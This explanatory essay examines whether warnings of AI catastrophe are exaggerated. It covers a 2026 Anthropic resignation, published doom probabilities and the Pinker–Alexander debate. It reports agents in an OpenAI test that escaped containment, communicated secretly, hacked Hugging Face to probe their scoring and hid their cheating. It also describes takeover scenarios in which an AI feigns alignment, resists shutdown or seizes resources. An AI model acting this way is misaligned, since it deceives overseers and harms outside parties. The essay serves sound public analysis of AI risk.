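# Does public talk of AI catastrophe overstate the danger?

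## What does it mean to say that AI risk commentary catastrophizes?

For more than a decade, some researchers, philosophers and company heads have warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could one day kill everyone or leave humanity powerless. Critics answer that this talk catastrophizes, meaning that it presents a remote or unproven disaster as likely and near. The dispute intensified in September 2026, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, and wrote that the people who build AI believe it could kill everybody within a few years. "Global catastrophizing" is a descriptive label for such talk, not the name of a school of thought, and plays on the older term "global catastrophic risk".

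### From the clinic to public speech

The word "catastrophize" comes from psychology. The American psychologist Albert Ellis reportedly coined "catastrophic thinking" in 1957, according to The Swaddle's *Why Some People Expect Catastrophes in Everyday Situations*. A person who thinks this way fixes on the worst possible outcome and treats it as the most probable. in.gr's *Νοιώθεις πάντα ότι βρίσκεσαι σε κατάσταση έκτακτης ανάγκης;* (2026), a Greek article that draws on the Guardian, gives a typical case. A manager asks to see an employee later in the day. The employee has never had a bad review, yet expects dismissal, then unemployment, then unpaid rent. This is a distortion because the conclusion is out of proportion to the threat, as the employee's clean record makes clear. Bunmi Olatunji, a psychologist at Vanderbilt University, adds in the same article that stress in a person's surroundings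 can make catastrophizing hard to tell from realism.

A therapist can often help without deciding whether the feared event will happen. In CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026), the therapist Jenny Matthews called concern about AI reasonable and looked for the point at which worry starts to consume a client's day. But a critic who accuses a newspaper column or a resignation letter of catastrophizing is disputing a claim about the world, and so has to show what the evidence supports and where the speaker went beyond it. Whether the speaker is calm or frightened doesn't settle whether the claim is exaggerated. A public warning also passes from the researcher to the reporter to the headline writer, and any of them can add the exaggeration.

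The strict clinical definition also fits few of the prominent people who warn about AI. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 10% considers survival nine times as likely, so they do not treat the worst outcome as the most probable. Criticism of public commentary therefore needs a looser standard, under which a speaker catastrophizes by treating the worst outcome as more likely or closer than the evidence supports. By that standard, a 10% estimate would be catastrophizing if the evidence supported one in a million, but even a 60% estimate would not be if the evidence supported it.

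Much then depends on which outcome the speaker means. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large worldwide harm, which may fall short of extinction. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would qualify, even if the survivors rebuilt everything. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them, regardless of how many people die. Most of the extinction scenarios start from superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. P(doom) is slang for a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable disaster, but both the event and the period vary from speaker to speaker. Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat*, for instance, explains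 it as the probability of a "large-scale catastrophe", which covers much more than extinction.

### From Bostrom's book to Coxon's resignation

Stories about artificial beings destroying their makers are old. In Karel Čapek's play *RUR* (1920), factory-made workers rebel and wipe out humanity. The modern argument that AI could destroy humanity owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) described how a machine far more capable than people might pursue goals incompatible with human survival.

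Two short texts brought the worry to a mass audience in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the call for a global pause as an example of a debate that leaves out trade-offs. In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who later won a Nobel prize, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

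The statement drew an early version of the catastrophizing charge. *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism* (2023), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, objected that the signers had left out AI's benefits and offered only the word "extinction" and two terrifying analogies, which were certain to excite the media. That is a complaint about emphasis. The statement gives no probability, date or mechanism that a critic could call exaggerated.

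Later warnings were more definite. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their title predicts with near certainty that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, but leaves open whether anyone will.

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Pacific time, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X. Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote; both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." He said that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, while those at Anthropic had, but believed that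 no rival would act responsibly and that they therefore had to reach superintelligence first. In the most widely shared line, he reported that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that this was not a marketing stunt, and that senior researchers who choose sensible-sounding words for the press express fear in private. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reprints most of the thread.

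Coxon claimed less than many readers thought. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) pointed out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. He also said that private companies should not make such a decision alone. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the race would push it to cut corners later. He told the same reporters that "the word doom is kind of silly." He had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

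On 9 September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.) "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and put his own estimate at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for solving alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". In a follow-up post, embedded in the original English in HuffPost Greece's *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η ΑΙ να «σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, he called the risk from present models low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

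Samuel Marks, a second Anthropic employee, stressed that he spoke for himself. He wrote that AI developers think their technology could cause "extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", perhaps in the next few years, and that concern tends to rise with seniority. He said developers continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe less responsible rivals would otherwise win. He added that their methods can "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour but cannot robustly align them, and that the plan, insofar as there is one, is to make AI systems good enough at alignment to align their own successors.

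Earlier events had made the public more receptive to the posts. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* recounts that in July an OpenAI model under test broke out of its isolated environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, and that Anthropic and Meta soon acknowledged hacks by their own systems. In the same month, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter in favour of tools to slow the pace of automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, noted that dramatic resignations were common in the industry but had mostly been at OpenAI; this time, current colleagues confirmed some of what the departing researcher had said. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that the thread had 169 million views by 13 September, and quotes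 the reply of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei: "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." At the end of the month, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that a leaked draft of Anthropic's share prospectus warned investors of "existential risks to humanity".

### How one forecast turns into another

Coxon's statements over those days show how a speaker can shift from one event to another. In the thread he wrote of extinction by the end of the decade. He told the Wall Street Journal that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already", which describes loss of control by the end of 2027. To WIRED he spoke of "a catastrophic outcome in the next few years", which could mean extinction or a lesser disaster. He may have had good grounds for each statement, but a listener who combines all three into one forecast will think he predicted extinction by the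 end of 2027, which he did not. He told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, because the worst they can do is hack into something and damage infrastructure.

Journalists similarly combined claims from two speakers. Coxon gave a date but no probability, while Hubinger gave a probability over a longer period. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's earlier date and credited the result to a single "whistleblower". Arc Digital's *Fear of Hypothetical AI Scenarios Distract from the Real World Problems* attributes the 10% to the researcher who resigned. Neither man forecast a 10% chance by 2030, so critics who attack that figure are responding to a claim the press put together.

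A commenter on the newsletter Interconnects argued that the Hugging Face hack already demonstrated a substantial risk of loss of control. The newsletter's writer replied that he did not expect this kind of misbehaviour to lead to extinction, but did expect it to raise the risk of moderate disasters. Their disagreement was useful because each specified the event he meant.

### Five criticisms and a defence

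"Catastrophizing" covers more than one complaint. Swoboda, Uuk, Lauwaert and colleagues (2025), in a philosophical study of the case against AI existential risk, observe that the criticism has appeared mainly in popular media. Short columns leave little room to keep objections apart, and the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) combines four. Its writer denies that AI is about to extinguish humankind, calls the forecasts prophecies, mocks the news outlets that have "taken the doomball and run with it", and complains that the warnings distract from job losses and the environmental damage of data centres. Other critics add a fifth objection, about the record of earlier prophecies.

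The most direct criticism is that the catastrophe scenarios are implausible. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely, because it depends on dubious assumptions about intelligence and society and because such a system would have to overcome many physical limits. Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, thinks computer scientists are so impressed by the mechanism that they misjudge its social setting. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate.

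Other critics object to putting numbers on the risk. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Jake Gold (2026) replied to Hubinger that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no established field has a track record of predicting one. Lay readers who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science will still assume it is an expert estimate. Michael Vermeer, who studies security risks at the research organisation RAND, similarly said that every extinction forecast rests on critical assumptions that nobody can test. This criticism could be correct whether the risk is high or low.

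The argument from failed prophecies relies on past predictions of catastrophe rather than on any evidence about AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) cites eminent people who predicted that the next war would end civilisation, among them Hans Morgenthau, who wrote in 1979 that nothing could prevent a third world war. Mueller sees alarm about AI as the latest example of the same habit. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* lists earlier fears that include the population bomb and peak oil.

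Media critics fault the journalists who pass the warning on. Prospect, a British magazine, describes Hinton's appearance on the BBC programme Newsnight on 9 September, where he called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" and the presenter's only response was "Wow. Oh my god." In the same article, the linguist Emily Bender objects to how journalists decide who counts as an expert, saying they are credulous towards industry insiders and pigeonhole outside critics as sceptics.

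The remaining criticisms are that such talk does harm and that it serves someone's interests. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warns that rules built around "a future fantasy" neglect the technology already in use. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) similarly complains that "catastrophizing about the future" steers investors' money to philosophers who work on future threats. Critics who question the motive usually suspect that talk of godlike machines helps to sell them.

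Defenders of the warnings also point to expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, in a reply that does not depend on Hubinger's figure. When the harm is the death of everyone, even a low probability yields a huge expected loss. In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a philosopher on the Effective Altruism Forum complains that colleagues who dismiss AI risk seldom make clear whether they think the risk is negligible or think people should ignore a risk that is not negligible. The first is a claim about the world and the second is a claim about how to decide, and the writer finds both unreasonable. Many defenders, including Hubinger and Yudkowsky, also deny that the probability is low, but the argument only requires some real chance of disaster. The Next Web notes that some serious researchers put that chance at effectively zero.

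### Why the claims stand or fall separately

Even if somebody proved tomorrow that a self-improving system could escape human control and kill everyone, Hubinger's 10% would still be a personal guess, newspapers could still attach the wrong date to it, and a company could still profit from the fear. But if his figure has no basis, that doesn't justify a smaller one. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, comes close to overlooking this. She writes that predictions about AI catastrophe are "all over the place because we are clueless", and in the same passage says the lower ones are probably more accurate. If nobody has a clue, she needs another reason to prefer the lower predictions.

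A speaker's motive and the record of past predictions don't settle the matter either. People can profit from a real danger, as locksmiths do from burglary. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) gives a long account of failed predictions of technological doomsday, but concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning and that readers should evaluate it apart from the trend. The claims do affect one another. If the scenarios were impossible, every frightening headline would mislead, and a long run of false alarms may be a reason to start from doubt. But a critic who establishes one claim still has to argue for the others.

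Several commentators hold mixed positions for this reason. The AI critic Gary Marcus, quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI will do soon but finds his account of the laboratories plausible and disconcerting. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls the extinction risk "completely unquantifiable" but rejects the theory that the warnings are marketing, arguing that they invite hearings and pauses just as the companies prepare to sell shares. Cal Newport, in *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people*, is as hostile to the Anthropic posts as anyone, but he takes the employees at their word. He accuses them of continuing to build something they believe could kill billions, an accusation that would lose its force if they were only advertising.

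The five criticisms also differ in how directly they bear on catastrophizing, which means a mismatch between claim and evidence. Implausible scenarios and baseless probabilities are direct examples of that mismatch, and past failures are indirect evidence of it. Media amplification may show that the public hears an exaggeration without showing that the researchers exaggerated. Harm and self-interest are the least relevant, because a warning could distract legislators and enrich the company whose staff gave it, and still describe the danger accurately.

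## Is an AI catastrophe as plausible as its warners say?

The most direct charge against the warnings is that the disasters they describe could hardly happen. The scenarios differ in detail, but nearly all of them depend on the same four premises:

1. AI systems come to exceed human ability in most of the skills that give people power.
2. Some of these systems pursue aims that nobody intended.
3. They gain the means to act on those aims in the physical world.
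4. People fail to stop them.

*AI 2027*, a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, tells the whole argument as a story. One of its authors is Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) quotes from the forecast's "race" ending. In that ending, a superintelligent system waits until its makers believe they have solved alignment. It cures most diseases and ends poverty. For about three months it builds factories and solar panels around the human population. In 2030, when people have become an obstacle, it kills nearly all of them with engineered diseases and sends drones after the survivors.

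Pinker has objected to stories of this kind for years. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes his complaint that their tellers start with a couple of assumptions and build a chain of reasoning on them, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". Some arithmetic supports the complaint. If each of the four premises had an even chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be about 6%. Each further detail the story needs lowers that figure. But the warners' case doesn't depend on drones or the year 2030. The catastrophe could involve a different weapon or come later, and these alternatives make it more probable. So a critic who finds *AI 2027* far-fetched still has to say which of the four premises is unlikely, and why.

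### Will AI systems outstrip people?

Alexander and Pinker argued publicly about this in the autumn of 2026. On 20 September, Alexander challenged Pinker to a debate before an audience. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, saying that such debates reward zingers and reduce a complex issue to two sides. He set out his arguments in the letter instead. Alexander answered at length by the end of the month, and Pinker replied again in November.

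Pinker says the warners treat intelligence as an amount of power, which they extrapolate from animals to dull people, to clever people and finally to an all-knowing machine. He sees any intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

Alexander replies that he needs no theory of intelligence. He argues that OpenAI's GPT-6 is more intelligent than its GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will surpass humans. He accepts that progress will eventually level off, but sees no good reason to expect this to happen just short of human ability. He adds that Pinker has doubted earlier advances too.

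Alexander also defends a single scale of intelligence. In people, scores on different mental tests rise and fall together, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Alexander cites studies that found a similar factor in rats and in primates. For AI, he cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that one factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' scores on tests that range from grammar to software engineering. Hanania had suggested, in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, that the objections to *g* were so bad that they may have misled its defenders into imagining one scale for humans, animals and machines. The 80% figure is some evidence that such a scale exists for current models, at least for skills that people have tested.

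Alexander's best comparison is between intelligence and size. It comes from a 2017 spoof paper in which Garfinkel and colleagues argued that no machine could ever be larger than a human, since size has many dimensions and nothing is big in all of them. A cruise ship is still bigger than a person, and "more intelligent" may likewise be clear when the gap is wide enough, even if it is vague when someone compares two clever people.

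This refutes the claim that superhuman intelligence makes no sense, but it is a weaker reply to Pinker's point about observation and experiment. A system that reasons a thousand times faster than a biologist still has to wait for the cells to grow. That counts against stories in which an AI goes from clever to unstoppable in a few weeks. It doesn't show that AI will stay below the human level, because human scientists work under the same limit. Winning a conflict also doesn't require omniscience, only a large enough lead over the other side.

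Recent progress supports Alexander's view of where AI capabilities are heading. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index, on which the best model rose from about 126 in March 2023 to 167 in September 2026. Nobody can tell from the index what score a system would need to outwit a government. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese summary of The Decoder's coverage, Pinker admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and didn't foresee how recklessly companies would release them. He also finds it ironic that many of the people who drove the race to release them came from the community that had warned about the danger.

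Other sceptics hardly contest this premise. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, has at times argued that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the range of human abilities) may already exist. He thinks the warnings are wrong for other reasons.

### Would they pursue aims nobody intended?

Pinker uses his point about intelligence and dominance to argue against stories such as the paperclip maximiser, in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything within reach into paperclips, including human bodies. He calls this scenario preposterous.

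The usual answer is that the paperclip machine in the story has no urge to dominate anyone and takes control because control yields more paperclips. Commenters under *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, a post about a 2022 exchange, thought Pinker had missed this when he mocked the idea of a tool with "an alpha-male lust for domination". They pointed him to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system can combine any level of intelligence with almost any final goal, and to instrumental convergence, the observation that a few intermediate goals help with almost every final one. Those intermediate goals are staying switched on, getting money and computing power, and keeping people from changing the final goal.

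Pinker's position is close to the orthogonality thesis, since he too holds that intelligence brings no particular desire with it. He and the warners disagree about whether a system would seize power because power would be useful to it. A surgeon would reach most of her goals sooner with a billion dollars, but hardly any surgeons rob banks, because they have other aims and habits that rule it out. Instrumental convergence is dangerous in a system that pursues one goal without limit, but its implications for a system with many conflicting tendencies are much less clear. Even Dario Amodei, one of the warners, has criticised the assumption that a model must pursue a single narrow goal in a perfectly consistent way, and his company's researchers find models far more complicated than that. Such a system could still be dangerous, since some of its tendencies may be harmful and its makers may not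 know which, but the paperclip maximiser is a poor guide to how it would fail.

Kaplan objects to any talk of AI having aims. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, he promised to call out every phrase that attributed intentions to these programs. He compared them to a toy that a child chokes on, which does harm its maker didn't expect, without any intent on the toy's part. He can't categorically rule out that AI will exterminate humanity, but he puts the danger on a par with aliens landing tomorrow, and he thinks people fear it mainly because of films. In a remark that the Los Angeles Times reprints, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute similarly says that words like "thinking" and "understanding" have misled people about computers since the field began.

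They are right about the language, but the premise doesn't depend on it. A chess program has no desire to win in Kaplan's sense, but it will still beat him. The argument requires behaviour that keeps heading for a result the system's designers didn't want. The comparison with the toy also fails in an important way. A toy stays on the high shelf where a parent puts it, but an AI agent, a program that works through a long task by itself, will often try another way when something blocks the first one. That persistence makes agents useful, but it also makes a badly specified task riskier than a badly designed toy.

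Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that rebel, like those in Kaplan's films. Mounk mentioned that some people therefore suspect models learn from science fiction how an AI is supposed to behave. If so, the stories could help bring about a little of what they describe.

Safety test results are hard to interpret. The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) says that newer models often do better than their predecessors on safety benchmarks, even as they grow more capable. Improving alignment would produce this pattern, but so would the early part of the scenario in *AI 2027*, where the system behaves well until it no longer has to. Sceptics can fairly object that if warners explain away every good result this way, no evidence could count against their claim. Cases in which models have visibly misbehaved are therefore stronger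 evidence than the tests they passed.

### Could they act on such aims?

Even a hostile superintelligence would need some way to kill people or to rule them. In 2025, Michael Vermeer and colleagues at RAND studied three possible routes to extinction: nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate manipulation of the climate. The Los Angeles Times reports that they concluded extinction "cannot be ruled out", but that all three routes require human action and any actor who tried would face significant constraints. Extinction is a demanding test of catastrophe, however, because every last survivor would have to be reached. An attempt that failed for that reason would still kill people.

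The fullest account of the physical obstacles is a 2023 essay in Noema by Blake Richards of McGill University and three other AI researchers. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence will arrive, then examine how species have died out. When one species drove another to extinction, it did so by competing for resources, hunting the other or ruining its environment, and superior intelligence was not the deciding factor. In the Late Devonian period, plants spread and changed the atmosphere, which probably helped to wipe out three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants.

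According to the essay, none of these mechanisms fits present AI. People supply AI with electricity, chips and cables, and a superintelligence would presumably recognise that it needed people, much as people need plants for oxygen. Such a system might find people superfluous only if mining, shipping, power generation, chip-making and construction all ran without human labour. The researchers expect that to take a long time, because robots improve far more slowly than software.

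The example of the plants also supports the warners. Plants had no hostile intentions and no intelligence, yet an enormous number of species died as a side effect of their growth. And *AI 2027* accounts for the dependence on human labour. Its AI spends months covering the land with factories and solar panels, and kills people only when it can do without them. In both texts, then, an AI would need an automated economy before it could safely dispose of humanity, but the texts differ on how long that would take. Given the state of robotics in 2023, the slow estimate was the natural one, and no one has since shown that an economy can run without people. The warners reply that a superintelligence would speed up robotics along with everything else, which is plausible but assumes much of what they have to prove.

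An AI could also get people to do the work. The Noema essay considers a system that manipulates humans into building power stations or launching weapons, and answers that society should teach people to resist the manipulation that AI already makes possible, as it teaches them to spot fraudulent emails. This advice is sensible, but it's a weak reply to the objection because people already build data centres as fast as they can for ordinary commercial reasons, without being tricked.

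Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also expect the economy to absorb AI slowly, but for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare it with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because firms and institutions had to reorganise around them. They argue that people can limit a system's power, meaning its capacity to alter its surroundings, however intelligent it becomes. A machine that took its orders as literally as the paperclip maximiser would fail at small jobs long before anybody trusted it with large ones.

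This is a better reason for calm than doubts about what models can do, because it would hold even if Alexander were right about GPT-9. But it has two weaknesses. First, some industries hand over work quickly. Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* describes a large and growing share of programmers who no longer write code but supervise agents that do. Second, a trial on small jobs catches only the faults that appear in small jobs. It would catch a system that took instructions too literally, but not one that misbehaved only when the stakes were high.

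### Would people stop them in time?

The Noema researchers rely mostly on what they call natural checkpoints. They argue that full automation would take many steps, and that people could halt at any of them. Governments would have to decide to build autonomous weapons of mass destruction before an AI could take them over, and people would have to build the data centres. They expect that humanity would see the danger coming and could give it priority then. Swoboda and colleagues count the appeal to checkpoints among the popular arguments against AI existential risk, along with an argument from human frailty.

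A checkpoint protects people only if somebody notices it, recognises what it means and has the power and the will to halt. Competition weakens that will. Coxon and Marks both described companies that carry on because they expect a less responsible rival to win otherwise, and a government that feared a rival's weapons would reason the same way. Speed makes checkpoints harder to notice in time. If AI systems began to design their successors, as Hubinger fears, several checkpoints could go by in the time a legislature needs to hold a hearing. People also disagree about what would count as a warning. By 2026 AI agents had broken into other companies' computers, which some observers saw as a warning and others as poor engineering.

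On the other side, OpenAI announced in late September 2026 that it would not release its latest model because of safety concerns. The Korea Times reports that the heads of the leading AI companies agreed at the White House to internal controls, outside audits and more oversight by their boards. The agreement is voluntary, and nobody knows whether the companies would keep to it if a competitor pulled ahead. Still, OpenAI's decision to hold back its newest model while its rivals kept theirs on sale is evidence against the theory that competition always beats caution.

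According to the argument from human frailty, the danger lies in people's failings rather than in machines. The Los Angeles Times column offers a version of this argument. Its writer says that the so-called rogue systems remained under their handlers' control, and that the handlers had encouraged the behaviour and stopped paying attention. He concludes that readers should worry about the humans.

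Careless management may well explain recent incidents. But that supports the catastrophe argument, because carelessness is one of the main ways people could fail to stop a dangerous system. A dam that breaks because engineers skipped inspections still floods the valley. If management is at fault, though, auditors, liability and better security could reduce the risk a good deal without any breakthrough in alignment, which is encouraging only while failures stay small enough to learn from.

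### What the Hugging Face incident shows

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran many agents in parallel and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. The agents found ways to communicate, got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and some of OpenAI's own. According to Singal, OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

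Kaplan told Mounk that the public has imagined something out of science fiction. He says OpenAI had switched off the models' safety controls, which was reasonable in a test, and he compares the result to a car crashing after its brake line is cut. The thousand agents were copies of a single program, each with its own problem to solve, not a criminal gang that someone had recruited. He calls it "completely false" that they broke out. In his view, the test environment failed, and the people responsible talk about rogue AI to divert attention from their own incompetence and negligence. The Korea Times agrees in milder terms. It attributes such incidents to flaws in oversight and engineering that ordinary security practices can fix, and describes the hacking as a faster or more sophisticated use of familiar methods.

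Much of this is persuasive, and it corrects the wilder headlines. But while agents with their safeguards removed can be expected to misbehave inside a test environment, these agents left it and harmed an outside party, and OpenAI learned of it from the victim. It is also little comfort that the agents were copies of one program, because a tendency that appears in one copy is likely to appear in hundreds at once. Weak containment explains how the agents could get out, but not why they left when OpenAI had set them a task inside.

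Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* takes a position between the two camps. Its writers have long criticised technological doomsaying, and they see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. They still find reason for concern, because the agents communicated secretly, violated instructions, hacked into outside databases and covered up their cheating. They add that software doesn't have to be autonomous or self-aware to do terrible damage. Worried observers similarly argue that it doesn't have to be malicious. A system that breaks into a company for a test score bears the company no ill will, and the paperclip maximiser bears none toward people.

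Of the four premises, the incident most supports the claim that people may fail to stop a misbehaving system. One of the world's best-funded AI companies ran a test it knew to be risky and lost track of it. The incident also supports a modest version of the claim about unintended aims. In pursuit of a goal that OpenAI's own test had given them, hundreds of agents did things the company had not asked for and had tried to prevent. Nothing in the incident suggests that they had an aim that would have outlived the test, or a plan to gain power over people. It also has little bearing on whether AI will surpass human ability in general, or whether a system could kill on a large scale, since the agents broke into computers, which skilled human hackers also do.

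Concluding from this incident that AI could cause human extinction therefore skips most of the argument. But blaming the incident only on carelessness also leaves something out, because the fix that Kaplan and the Korea Times recommend, better containment, has to keep working as the agents inside get better at finding gaps, which ordinary software doesn't do.

Experts remain divided over how far to extrapolate. A Korea Times editorial cites the International AI Safety Report, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and Stanford's AI Index as evidence that extinction scenarios are "far from an expert consensus". That is a fair objection to anyone who presents extinction as the field's settled view. But the division isn't evidence that the risk is negligible, because it means experts haven't agreed that AI is safe either. The editorial goes too far when it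 suggests that the danger is remote because experts disagree.

### Catastrophe without a takeover

So far both sides have mostly argued about a single dramatic event in which a superior machine turns on humanity, but some researchers worry about a slower process. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), contrasts the "decisive" kind of catastrophe with an "accumulative" kind, in which many smaller disruptions weaken a society's ability to recover until an ordinary shock makes it collapse. Writers on global risk use the word "polycrisis" for crises that make one another worse, and the accumulative argument applies this idea to harms that AI causes or aggravates.

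Suppose that cyberattacks become cheap and constant, so that hospitals, banks and power companies fail more often. Convincing fakes make it hard for people to agree on what happened or whom to blame. Many workers lose their jobs at about the same time, tax revenue falls, and governments have less money and less trust to respond with. Then a pandemic or a war begins. Each of these problems might have been manageable alone, but together they could kill a great many people, even though no machine has taken over. If they also destroyed the institutions that people need to rebuild, the loss could be permanent and therefore existential.

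Several of the objections above don't apply to this route. It doesn't require superintelligence, so Pinker's doubts about a single scale of intelligence don't count against it. Nor does it require unintended aims, because criminals, companies and governments can supply the aims. The machines don't need robots or automated mines, because people keep the economy running throughout. Checkpoints also help less, because no single step looks like the time to stop.

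The sceptics also accept many of the dangers that the warners describe. Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unrestrained AI agents seriously, and according to IT之家 he wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control. Kaplan lists biological warfare among the real existential risks, and says that AI systems can do a lot of damage if companies fail to test them properly. The Noema researchers fear that manipulative AI could damage democracy and the social fabric, though they doubt that such harm would be existential. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, Robbins (2026) says that Pinker and Alexander agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it, and that they disagree only about its nature. This understates their disagreement, since Alexander wants an international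 agreement to slow AI down and Pinker trusts engineering. But a person can reject every story about a rogue superintelligence and still expect serious trouble from AI.

The slow route has its own weakness, which is that societies adapt. Banks improve their security after a theft, and voters punish governments that let hospitals fail. Harms that arrive one at a time give people a chance to learn, which a sudden takeover would not. Anyone who predicts an accumulating catastrophe has to explain why the damage would build up faster than people could repair it, and why it would be permanent when most countries have eventually recovered from wars, plagues and depressions. Kasirzadeh's distinction allows for such an explanation but doesn't provide evidence that AI will push any society past the point of recovery. That evidence would have to come from how well hospitals, courts and elections cope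 with the harms AI is already causing.

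## What do the published probabilities of AI doom rest on?

Nobody has gathered that evidence yet, but many people have estimated the probability of catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists some of the best-known estimates. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, puts the probability of doom at 99.99%. Elon Musk has said about 20%, Geoffrey Hinton 10% to 20%, and Dario Amodei 10% to 25% for a "catastrophic outcome". Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton told CNN that anybody who offers such a figure is "really just making a wild guess".

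Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the panic in September when millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely share probabilities of AI doom. Most of these people had no way to know whether anyone had calculated the numbers.

### Counting, modelling and guessing

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster can defend a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count past cases, as a car insurer does when it looks at how often similar drivers have crashed. Those drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases used for comparison. The second is to work from a model of how the event comes about. A forecaster who can do neither must rely on personal judgment.

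Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by counting and modelling, so nobody has to trust their instincts. They have recorded thousands of small impacts, and from these they can extrapolate how often a huge one should occur, although nobody has ever seen one. They can then use data from nuclear tests and a little physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky with dust and ruin harvests worldwide.

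Forecasters have no past cases from which to calculate the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Extinction has never happened, but that would be true right up to the day it did. Forecasters have tried other reference classes, including extinct animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether superintelligence is possible or whether people would lose control of it. The choice of class also largely determines the estimate. The risk looks tiny if AI is grouped with earlier technologies, none of which wiped out humanity, but much larger if it is grouped with capable species that move into a habitat and displace the ones already there.

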